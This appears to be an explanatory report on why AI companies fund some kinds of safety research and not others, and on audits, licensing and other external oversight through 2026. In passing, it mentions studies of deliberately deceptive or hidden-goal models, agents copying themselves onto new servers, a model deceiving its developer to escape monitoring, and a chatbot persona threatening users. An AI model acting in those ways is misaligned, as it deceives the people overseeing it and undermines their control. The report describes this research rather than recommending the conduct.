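# Corporate funding of AI safety research and industry positions on external oversight

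## What do AI safety research and external oversight consist of?

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Many work for frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. External oversight means checks on a developer by people it does not employ or control, such as regulators, auditors, outside researchers and courts. A developer may agree to these checks, or a law may require them. A company that pays for safety research often also pays lobbyists to shape the laws under which outsiders could check its work.

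### Kinds of safety research

Much technical safety research consists of training models to behave as their makers intend. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers people would rate highly more likely. Human ratings are expensive, and they are unreliable when the raters cannot follow the answer, so researchers also look for substitutes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes one called constitutional AI, in which a model grades answers against a fixed set of principles that humans have written.

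Interpretability researchers try to work out why a model gives a particular answer, which people can't tell just by reading the numbers that make up its weights. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found patterns inside a medium-sized language model that corresponded to ideas such as deception and unsafe code. Strengthening or weakening a pattern changed the model's behaviour. They presented this as a sign that the method might one day improve safety, but said that large questions remained open.

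Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities by giving them tasks such as helping to design a biological weapon. They use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs or whether to release it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has measured how close AI agents come to copying themselves onto new servers and running there without help.

All of this can happen before anyone outside the company uses the model. Deployment-stage research studies how AI systems affect people and institutions once they are in use. A researcher might ask whether a model that helps sort hospital patients by urgency treats similar patients differently according to race or income. Strauss, Moure and colleagues argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that laboratory tests cannot settle this, because a model's output varies with the wording of the request and the software around it. A safeguard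 in the developer's own chatbot may be missing when another business builds a product on the same model. The companies hold the records that would show the effects, and outside researchers mostly have to work from press reports of incidents and publicly available chat logs.

Policy research is about which rules, institutions and public measures should govern AI, and what effects they have. It does not itself change how a model behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an audit of a frontier developer should cover and how much confidence different audits deserve, and proposes a body to supervise the auditors.

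Product controllability research is research that makes a company's own models follow instructions and stay within set limits. It includes training on human feedback. It also includes interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities when a company uses them to correct or restrain its own models, though the same tests can be a form of oversight when an outside evaluator runs them. The term doesn't cover deployment-stage research or policy research.

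However, safety research overlaps with capabilities research, and Delaney and colleagues find no clear line between them. Training on human feedback is the best example. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also turned out to be a large part of what made chatbots useful. Without it, a model tends merely to continue a text instead of responding to what the user wants. Spending on the technique makes a product both safer and better, and is hard to divide between the two purposes. Testing can also advance both kinds of research. To find out what a model can do at its most dangerous, testers give it extra tools and training, and in doing so they may learn how to make models more capable in general.

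Topics can also move from one kind of research to the other. Strauss and colleagues contend that companies increasingly treat bias as a trait of the model, to be dealt with before release, whereas it used to be a statistical pattern that researchers looked for in real decisions. A paper's topic therefore doesn't reliably show which kind of research it is. The label is also not a criticism, because a model that ignores the limits set for it endangers the public as well as its maker's sales.

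### Forms of external oversight

The weakest check is a safety framework, a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Readers can see what the company has promised, but they can't compel it to comply if the framework is voluntary. Companies still write their own commitments under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. But the law requires large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

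Incident reports give outsiders facts about what has gone wrong. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The report goes to a state office, so officials learn more than the public does. Reporting duties depend heavily on how the law defines an incident. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the incidents covered by Illinois's 2026 law: stolen weights or loss of control, if someone dies or is injured; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent that broke into another firm's computers and did modest damage would probably not qualify.

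Federal agencies adopted a broader definition in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, their guidance defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies or controls, and it also covers near-misses. The guidance would cover the break-in, but companies don't have to follow it.

A developer can go further and give outside testers access to a model before release, or to information that ordinary users never see. Testers then get first-hand evidence, but their position is weak. Brundage and colleagues report that such access usually rests on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what comes out. A tester who objects can refuse the work or quit, but this gives them little leverage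 because another tester may be willing to do it.

In a third-party audit, an independent body examines whether a developer meets a stated standard and reports its findings. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change from frameworks to audits as a shift from disclosure to verification. An outside tester may look only at the model, but an auditor can also read the company's records and interview its staff if a contract or law secures that access. The public would normally see a summary or a redacted report, while the board, and sometimes a regulator, would see the full report.

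Supporters of third-party AI audits often compare them with financial audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, mentions that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose fraud destroyed both firms. This example complicates the comparison because auditors paid by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient.

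There is a technical limit too. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The first level is the best of current practice. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. An audit now therefore rests in part on the company's word. (Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators that could gain business if audits spread, which is a reason for care with its recommendations, less so with this admission.)

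Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that government testing before release can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. In the United States such testing is formally voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer may decline to take part.

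Officials may learn a lot in those 30 days, but the public learns almost nothing. The benchmarks are classified, and the administration finished the framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Two months later, outsiders still could not tell which models it covered, as Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

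Licensing is the strongest form of oversight, because the developer may not release a model until an authority approves it. The June order states that it authorises no such requirement. A bill that Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in November 2026 would come close to licensing. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for 30 days, extendable by another 30, and could generally release them only if they carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

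Some critics say that the United States already has a licensing system in practice. By July 2026 the government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) concluded that companies that refuse the voluntary tests can expect retaliation, and called the result "a licensing system in disguise". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, reaches a similar conclusion. The two organizations seldom agree about regulation, which gives their shared conclusion some weight, but one forced suspension is weak evidence of how officials will treat the next company that refuses testing.

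Legal liability is another check, but it applies only after someone has been harmed. Families have sued Character.ai, a chatbot company, alleging that its bots encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves. A plaintiff whose case goes forward can win damages and can use the court to demand internal documents, which most outside testers cannot do. But the plaintiff generally has to show that the product caused the injury. Liability can also discourage openness. Strauss and colleagues call it economically rational for companies to keep detailed records of their systems private, since the records might reveal bias or manipulation that a court could hold against them.

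### Voluntary and mandatory checks

Extensive checks can still be voluntary. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House committing them to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. On paper, this goes well beyond a published framework. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirement. President Trump described it as morally binding.

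In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Illinois law will not require audits until 2028, but the state will be able to fine a developer that fails to publish what the law requires. Voluntary audits can start sooner, but a company can drop them when they become inconvenient.

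### The actors

Frontier developers build the models, employ many of the safety researchers and decide how much access outsiders get where no law sets it. Their trade groups, such as TechNet, lobby for many companies at once and may take positions that a member would not defend under its own name. Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz profit if the companies grow, and some fund political campaigns themselves. A company's statements can therefore differ from its lobbying, its trade groups' actions and what its executives and investors fund, so each needs separate evidence.

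Philanthropic funders support work that companies might not. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study by Strauss and colleagues. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test developers' models, but they need the developers' permission to see anything confidential.

Government institutes test models and develop standards for the state. Britain has one, and Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026). The American institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press reporting in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The article adds that Congress began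 asking in August why the institute had stopped publishing its safety reports.

The companies under scrutiny pay for much of the research, hold most of the evidence and have a say in the rules. Whether that harms the public depends on what their incentives lead them to fund, whether work on controlling their own products displaces policy research that would otherwise be done, and what they did for and against audits and regulation between 2023 and December 2026.

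## Why would a company fund one kind of safety research and not another?

A profit-maximising company funds research when it expects to gain more than the research costs, regardless of how much others would gain. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that this leaves society with too little basic research, because the findings are often worth far more to society as a whole than to the firm that pays for them.

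In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave three reasons to expect firms to underinvest in research. Research is risky, and a firm can't insure against failure without weakening its own incentive to succeed. A firm also can't keep all the benefits of its research. If tests show that a metal resists high heat, other inventors may try related metals, and no workable patent law would make all of them pay for the hint. Finally, because a finding costs almost nothing to pass on, it does the most good when everyone can use it free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, whose results mostly feed into more research.

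Funders keep more of the benefit from some kinds of safety research than from others. If Google trains its chatbot to follow instructions more reliably, it has a better product to sell. If it works out how an auditor could catch a developer lying about its tests, most of the benefit goes to the public and other companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies standard economics to exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and results that others can easily use, and concludes that we should strongly suspect an undersupply. That conclusion is an inference from how research works elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied safety investment in the AI market directly.

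### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend $10 million on making its own model more reliable, which would bring in $30 million in sales at no further cost. The developer would gain $20 million, so it funds the project.

Another $10 million would pay for a new method of auditing frontier developers. The method would be worth $100 million to society, including $4 million to each of five developers, whose customers would trust them more. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $6 million. If all five split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million and get $4 million in benefits.

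Now suppose the method would make a law requiring audits more likely, raising the chance that each developer has to spend $10 million on compliance by 50 percentage points. The expected cost to each developer is $5 million.

| Each paying developer's position, in $ million | One pays alone | Five share the cost | Five share, and a law becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the method | 4 | 4 | 4 |
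| Share of research cost | −10 | −2 | −2 |
| Expected compliance cost | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Total | −6 | 2 | −3 |

The pool is fragile even without the law. If four developers pay, the fifth gets the full $4 million for nothing, so each would rather let the others pay. They can solve this by agreeing to go ahead only if all five sign. The Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers already cooperate on safety, could broker such a deal.

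The expected compliance cost is a harder problem because each developer would now lose $1 million even if somebody else paid for the research. All five would therefore prefer that nobody did it, even though society would still gain $65 million after paying for the research and compliance.

The result depends on the research making the law more likely. If the developers are sure an audit law is coming anyway, they will pay to comply whether or not they fund the method. The $5 million then no longer affects their decision, and they again have reason to pool their funding. They might gain more than before, since a good method could make audits cheaper.

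Arrow's remedy for underinvestment was for the government or another nonprofit body to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests another remedy, which is to require developers by law to insure themselves through an insurer they jointly own. This would in effect make them join a common venture in safety research.

### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues examined what reasons Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had to pursue each topic in technical safety research. They considered each company's reputation, the regulations it faces or expects, and how useful the research would make its models. They reasoned from public information and did not see the companies' budgets.

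Companies train models on human feedback mainly to make them more useful. Usefulness is also a reason to fund research on honesty, because customers can rely on a model for more important tasks if it invents fewer facts. But companies want results soon, so Delaney and colleagues expect them to prefer feedback methods they can use now over speculative ones such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges.

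Some safety research would make products less useful. An AI agent might gather money or other resources because they help with almost any goal, a tendency researchers call power-seeking. Some ways of preventing it would also make agents worse at the long, complicated tasks that make up much of what customers would pay for. Some researchers hope to replace today's training methods with designs they can prove safe. A company has little commercial reason to fund this work while the present methods work well, especially as the safer systems may be less capable at first.

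Companies that want to protect their reputations have more reason to fund work on failures that the public will notice and blame on them. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot took on a persona called Sydney and threatened users. If AI systems from several companies interact badly, it may be unclear whose fault it is, so each company has less reason to study the problem. Most customers won't notice progress in interpretability, but technical recruits will, and Delaney and colleagues think this helps with hiring.

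Regulation can encourage or discourage interpretability research. Rules that require companies to explain automated decisions give them a reason to study it, but a company may also fear that progress will lead to burdensome rules that depend on it. This fear is a weaker reason to hold back if the company expects the rules anyway, because understanding its models better than its rivals do would then give it an advantage.

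Companies may do too little work on tests for dangerous abilities, but the bigger risk is that they will make the tests too easy. Regulators increasingly ask for such tests, and a company that develops its own can fit them to its working methods or make them look stricter than they are. Paying outsiders to design the tests only partly solves this problem, since they also have a reason to be lenient.

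Delaney and colleagues did not cover policy research, but the same reasoning applies. A company can gain a great deal from a study that supports the rules it wants. The profit motive is therefore consistent with companies funding policy research, but it implies that they will be choosy about the questions and perhaps the researchers.

It is harder to explain why a company would neglect deployment-stage research. Companies already hold records of how people use their models, so the research should be cheap for them, and the findings could improve their products. If they still neglect it, they may have some reason not to want the findings.

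### The incentive not to look

Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies may avoid studying or publicising harms when the findings could put off customers or change how regulators treat the product. Lawsuits are another concern. Delaney and colleagues give the example of a company that deliberately builds a small deceptive model to study deception. If one of its products later deceives someone and causes harm, the research may help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger and was negligent.

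Meta's recent trials show how costly internal research can be. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, and it was ordered to pay $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for negligent design, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. Both companies said they would appeal. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* reports that the Los Angeles jury relied heavily on internal documents and research. According to one 2019 presentation, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Olaizola Rosenblat's *The Jury Has Spoken on Big Tech. Now It’s US Lawmakers’ Turn* (2026) describes another internal Meta study, in which depression, anxiety and loneliness improved among people randomly assigned to stop using Facebook and Instagram.

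Meta hired social scientists partly to show that it took such risks seriously. *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) observes that their work can become a liability. AI companies may be even more exposed. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that legal experts do not think it covers AI models, which generate their own content. Character.ai, OpenAI and Google already face consumer safety and wrongful death suits, according to Futurism's *Bells Tolling*.

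A company that fears its own findings can keep them private or avoid producing them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes documents that four Meta employees gave to Congress. The employees alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm to children, and that its lawyers had told researchers not to collect sensitive data, including on children using virtual reality headsets. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

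Companies may also keep research private because they worry that people will misinterpret it. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst gave a Tennessee jury this reason for not releasing the company's user research. He thought people had misinterpreted the research after a famous leak. Outsiders can't easily tell this worry from a fear of lawsuits, since a company would withhold the research in either case.

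The problem extends beyond social media. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence, and says there is no reason why AI should be different. That is plausible, but it establishes a motive without showing that any frontier developer has acted on it.

The threat of lawsuits doesn't always discourage research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot harms some users and a fix would cost $20 million. If the company never investigates, it expects to pay $15 million in damages. If it investigates and does nothing, it expects to pay $40 million, because a jury would punish it for knowing about the problem and not fixing it. Not investigating is therefore the cheapest option. But if courts made the company pay $30 million even when it didn't know, finding and fixing the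 problem would save it $10 million, minus the cost of the study.

Damages for the harm itself therefore encourage research, while extra damages for knowing about it discourage research on problems that are expensive to fix. A company that has already found such a problem may hide it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that asbestos companies were among the first to notice that their product damaged lungs, and that Exxon had compelling evidence of climate change by the late 1970s. Neither industry had a remedy that would preserve its profits, and both kept quiet. Strauss and colleagues want legal safe harbours for companies that open their data to outside researchers. In principle, a safe harbour could remove the extra damages for knowing about a harm while keeping companies liable for the harm itself.

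*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered technical failures far more often than harms to society. The results suggest that disclosure caught up with events only where someone could hold the company to account. These filings are a poor guide to what a company studies in private, though, since their purpose is to describe risks to the company.

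### Values, customers and the industry's reputation

Companies don't always act to maximise profit. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in the founding of all three companies they studied. They left values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell which topics the founders would favour based on their values, and because the companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes grow.

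A company's values seem to influence which safety research it funds. In one study's sample, Anthropic published most of the interpretability papers, which the study suggests may have more to do with the company's values and history than with general corporate incentives. Anthropic researchers also published the best-known study of deliberately deceptive models, which found that the deception generally survived safety training. Commercial incentives don't easily explain that publication, since it could alarm the public, encourage regulation and help plaintiffs, and it did little for the product.

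Economists have long recognised that researchers and their funders have motives other than money, a point Arrow stressed. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) looked back on two early papers and found their approach too narrow. He argued that economists also had to study how scientific communities work, who funds research and who does it. Frontier developers hire many people from those communities, who bring their own ideas about which problems matter.

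Employees' values can also affect profits. If a good researcher would leave a company that neglected safety, paying for safety research may be cheaper than replacing the researcher. The company might then fund the same projects whether or not its leaders cared about them.

Customers' demand for reliable models also gives a developer a reason to invest in safety, even if the developer never pays for an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of the mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer model.

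The developer may still invest too little in safety, because it decides how much to spend before it negotiates prices, and the agencies then keep part of the benefit. In the model, a developer that charges a subscription fee gets a share of the benefit equal to its bargaining power. If that is one half, safety training that costs $10 million and is worth $16 million to the agencies earns the developer only $8 million. The agencies would be better off paying the developer a little extra to do the training, but each negotiates separately and no one arranges the payment.

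Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training can reduce. It leaves out catastrophes, and its main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers. It therefore helps explain why companies fund product controllability research, but explains little about audit methods. People who never buy the product have even less influence on its price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that fall on third parties, or that are delayed or hard to trace. It adds that a company that spends heavily on reducing risk may fall behind its rivals.

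Rivals share a strong interest in preventing disasters, because a disaster at one company could frighten customers away from all of them or lead to strict laws for the whole industry. In the audit example, the method might also save each developer an expected $4 million by making a disaster at a rival less likely. Each would then gain $8 million for $7 million in research and compliance costs, so the pool would be worth joining again. This might explain why a company would share safety methods with competitors.

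Public warnings about AI are weaker evidence of sincere concern than they may seem. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) compares AI companies with tobacco companies but acknowledges that some AI leaders openly discuss the dangers of their technology. One cynical explanation is that they want regulators to see them as the only people who can manage those dangers. Spending money on research with no commercial value would be better evidence of concern, because it costs a company more than issuing warnings does.

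### How to tell the explanations apart

If companies choose research mainly for its usefulness, funding for a topic should rise once someone finds a way to sell the results, whoever runs the company. Developers with customers in hospitals or banks should also spend more on reliability than developers that sell entertainment.

If companies underfund research because its benefits spread to others, those that can use a finding in many products should fund more basic research, as Nelson suggested in 1959. Outside money should also easily fix the shortfall, because developers would welcome a foundation or government paying for the audit method and would have no reason to withhold the data it needed.

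Developers that fear the findings of safety research would resist it even if it cost them nothing. They would refuse access to outside researchers or insist on approving what they publish. After the verdicts of March 2026, such developers would probably also have cut back research on harm to users more than other safety work, or stopped publishing it. A safe harbour would probably bring some of it back.

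If leaders' values influence funding, companies that sell similar products would likely fund different safety research. A company whose leaders are committed to safety would likely keep funding research with no commercial use when competition gets tougher, and would sometimes publish results that embarrass it. A company that cares mainly about recruitment may do the same while good researchers are scarce, but it has less reason to pay for work that outsiders will never hear about. If companies fear a disaster that would hurt them all, they would likely share safety methods with rivals and accept rules that bind everyone.

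Published papers give only partial evidence of why companies fund the safety research they do. A company may hide its most valuable safety methods from competitors, and Delaney and colleagues point out that some work on resisting attacks stays secret because publishing it would help attackers.

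## What do companies' published safety papers cover?

AI companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety research, but they publish many of the results. Delaney and colleagues counted the papers published from January 2022 to July 2024, and Strauss and colleagues counted those from January 2020 to March 2025. Both counts are now out of date, but newer evidence allows a partial test of their findings and predictions.

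### Technical safety papers, 2022–2024

Delaney and colleagues wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for papers, and a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. This gave them 80 papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help people misuse them. They put each paper in the best-fitting category based on its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices. In September 2024 they corrected their figures, because faulty code had left out some relevant papers.

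| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Work out how a model reaches its answers | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep a model's behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous properties | 9 | 11% |
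| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to gather resources | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | Make a model's statements match the information it holds | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find new kinds of AI system that allow stronger guarantees of safety | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Build simple misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
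| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Stop a model from doing harm even if it works against its developer | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback and interpretability made up 50 of the 80 papers. The counts in the lower half of the table are too small to rank. Model organisms, for example, had only one paper.

A single company can also dominate a category. Delaney and colleagues write that Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, although they count 19 in the category. The 17 may be left over from the uncorrected version. Even if other companies published both missing papers, Anthropic would still have published 63% of the category. The large share for interpretability therefore reflects Anthropic's work more than that of AI companies in general.

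The zeros don't mean that the companies did no research. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations for testing whether AI agents cooperate, but the sample excluded it because of details such as who the first author was and which words were in the title. Delaney and colleagues say that their zero for multi-agent safety understates how much work companies were doing.

The study covered only technical research, so it excluded policy papers. It also excluded work on reducing the risks of systems already in use and technical work that supports governance, such as ways to make powerful models harder to steal. Its counts therefore can't show that companies neglect policy or deployment-stage research.

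### Research on AI in use, 2020–2025

Strauss and colleagues included both policy and deployment-stage research. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They found 9,439 papers on generative AI with at least one author at one of these institutions, then roughly halved the list by searching for words such as "safety", "bias" and "governance". Using a language model to screen titles and abstracts, they removed about two-thirds of the remaining papers. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model also sorted into eight categories.

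Many of the papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers gave each institution a fraction of the credit. Suppose two of a paper's ten authors work at OpenAI, three at Stanford and five at a university outside the sample. OpenAI gets 0.2 of a paper and Stanford gets 0.3. If 100 later papers cite it, OpenAI gets 20 citations and Stanford gets 30. The other half is left out of the totals. This stops a company from getting full credit for a paper when only one of its employees contributed, but it gives the person who led the work no more weight than anyone else.

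After this adjustment, the universities had 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies had 1,527. The companies' safety research on alignment (training models to behave as people intend) and testing grew quickly, but they consistently published little on policy and governance or on risks after deployment. The universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias.

Testing is harder to classify than alignment, because a test can examine a product that people already use. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models review the testing papers and concluded that only about 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in use. That share was about the same for companies and universities.

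A separate keyword search for high-risk topics matched 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. Going by the percentages given for each topic, only about two in five of the matches were safety papers. Among the matches on finance, the share was 18%.

The gap between companies and universities differs by topic. The table shows adjusted paper counts per 1,000 papers on generative AI.

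| Topic | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 8 | 16 |
| Marketing and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addictiveness) | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Medicine, misinformation and finance more than account for the gap. Part of the gap may have little to do with commercial incentives, because Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington all have medical schools, whose staff would naturally write about hospitals and clinicians.

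Companies published about twice as large a share of papers on accuracy as universities did. This fits the commercial incentive to make models useful.

On flattery, persuasion and addictiveness, the two shares were almost equal. A company that feared its own findings would have good reason to avoid these topics, so a larger gap would have been stronger evidence of that fear. But the comparison may make the companies look better than they should, because they have records of how people use their products, which university researchers mostly lack, and could publish much more on these topics with the same effort. The numbers are also tiny, with only six company papers on behaviour.

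Universities' share is also low, at 6%, which suggests that commercial incentives are not the only reason these topics are neglected. Lack of data is another likely reason, and researchers everywhere may also find it easier to run a benchmark on a model than to follow patients or job applicants for a year.

Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% versus 12%). This counts against the idea that companies neglect safety research in general. However, the category includes alignment, which also improves products, so the higher share isn't good evidence that companies are more willing to give up profit for safety.

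### Problems with the data

Keyword searches miss relevant papers. For medicine, Strauss and colleagues used keywords about hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so a paper about diagnosing patients might not match. They found no company or university papers on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them. But in March 2025, the last month of their sample, Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They analysed more than three million conversations and ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, partly to study emotional dependence on the chatbot. One paper would barely change the 4% figure, but this one shows that a company sometimes studies this kind of harm and publishes the results.

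The researchers also used different sources for different institutions. They took papers and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but did not search Meta's, so they probably undercounted Meta's work. They needed Anthropic's website because their database contained none of its papers. They counted all Anthropic and OpenAI publications as research on generative AI, but counted a university paper only if it contained a term such as "language model".

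Some figures seem to conflict. In one table, the totals for all generative AI papers add up to 8,261, which is 1,178 short of the stated 9,439. There are exactly 1,178 safety papers, so the row labelled "all" almost certainly excludes them. This also explains a mismatch in the adjusted totals. The number of university papers on medicine still differs between the text (57) and the table (53), but the difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

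Missing papers matter more for citations. Company papers averaged 78 citations each and university papers 22, so the topics companies choose probably have a large influence on other researchers. But these averages depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked the main version of OpenAI's best-known paper on human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations, equal to nearly three-quarters of the 17,709 they recorded for all of OpenAI's work. Including it would have made the companies' influence look greater.

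Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm the earlier findings of Delaney and colleagues, but the two studies aren't fully independent because Strauss and colleagues reused the earlier study's list of Anthropic and OpenAI papers.

### How the predictions turned out

Delaney and colleagues also predicted that companies would continue to do little research on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. They expected some growth in research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

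The prediction about model organisms now looks wrong. Delaney and colleagues allowed that Anthropic might continue this research despite the risk of bad publicity, and it did. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it; three succeeded. OpenAI took up similar work. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues studied models that misbehaved widely after training on bad advice in a narrow area, and found a pattern inside the models that drove the misbehaviour.

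Google DeepMind's interpretability team counted getting models to reveal secret goals among its field's successes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety. Deliberately flawed models are useful for this research because whoever planted the goal knows what it is and can check whether a detection method finds it. That gives companies a practical reason to build them, which may outweigh the bad publicity.

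The prediction about multi-agent safety has held up better. Delaney and colleagues thought the topic would become more relevant as companies sold more AI agents, but that companies would still have little reason to study failures that nobody could clearly blame on them. Strauss and colleagues found hardly any company research on the safety of agents up to March 2025, despite a boom in agent products.

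In April 2025 Google DeepMind's safety team published a detailed research agenda. According to the Future of Life Institute, it named four kinds of risk but concentrated on misuse and on models that act against their developers' intentions. It set aside structural risks, which arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact. Another Google DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025), addressed risks from such interactions. It argued that very advanced abilities might first appear in groups of cooperating agents, and proposed market rules and oversight for these groups.

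Research on safety by design also seems to have stayed rare. The best-known approach is to prove mathematically that the risk from a system is below some limit. The Future of Life Institute found no published numerical limits on the risk of losing control of an AI system at any of the nine companies it assessed. Google DeepMind's agenda keeps today's kind of AI system and relies on training models well and putting security measures around them. A company could still be doing early research on alternatives, since it would have no numerical limit to publish until that research succeeded.

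Work on control has become more prominent, as Delaney and colleagues expected. Google DeepMind proposes in its agenda that a developer could justify releasing a model by showing that its safeguards would catch any misbehaviour. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the documents it publishes with new models now cover how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning. Both companies can use such methods on models they already sell.

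### A newer count of the whole field

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) identified 2,182 safety papers among the 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Silva mainly wanted to find out whether safety researchers study harm to Black people, and none of the safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. The data also show which topics safety researchers choose.

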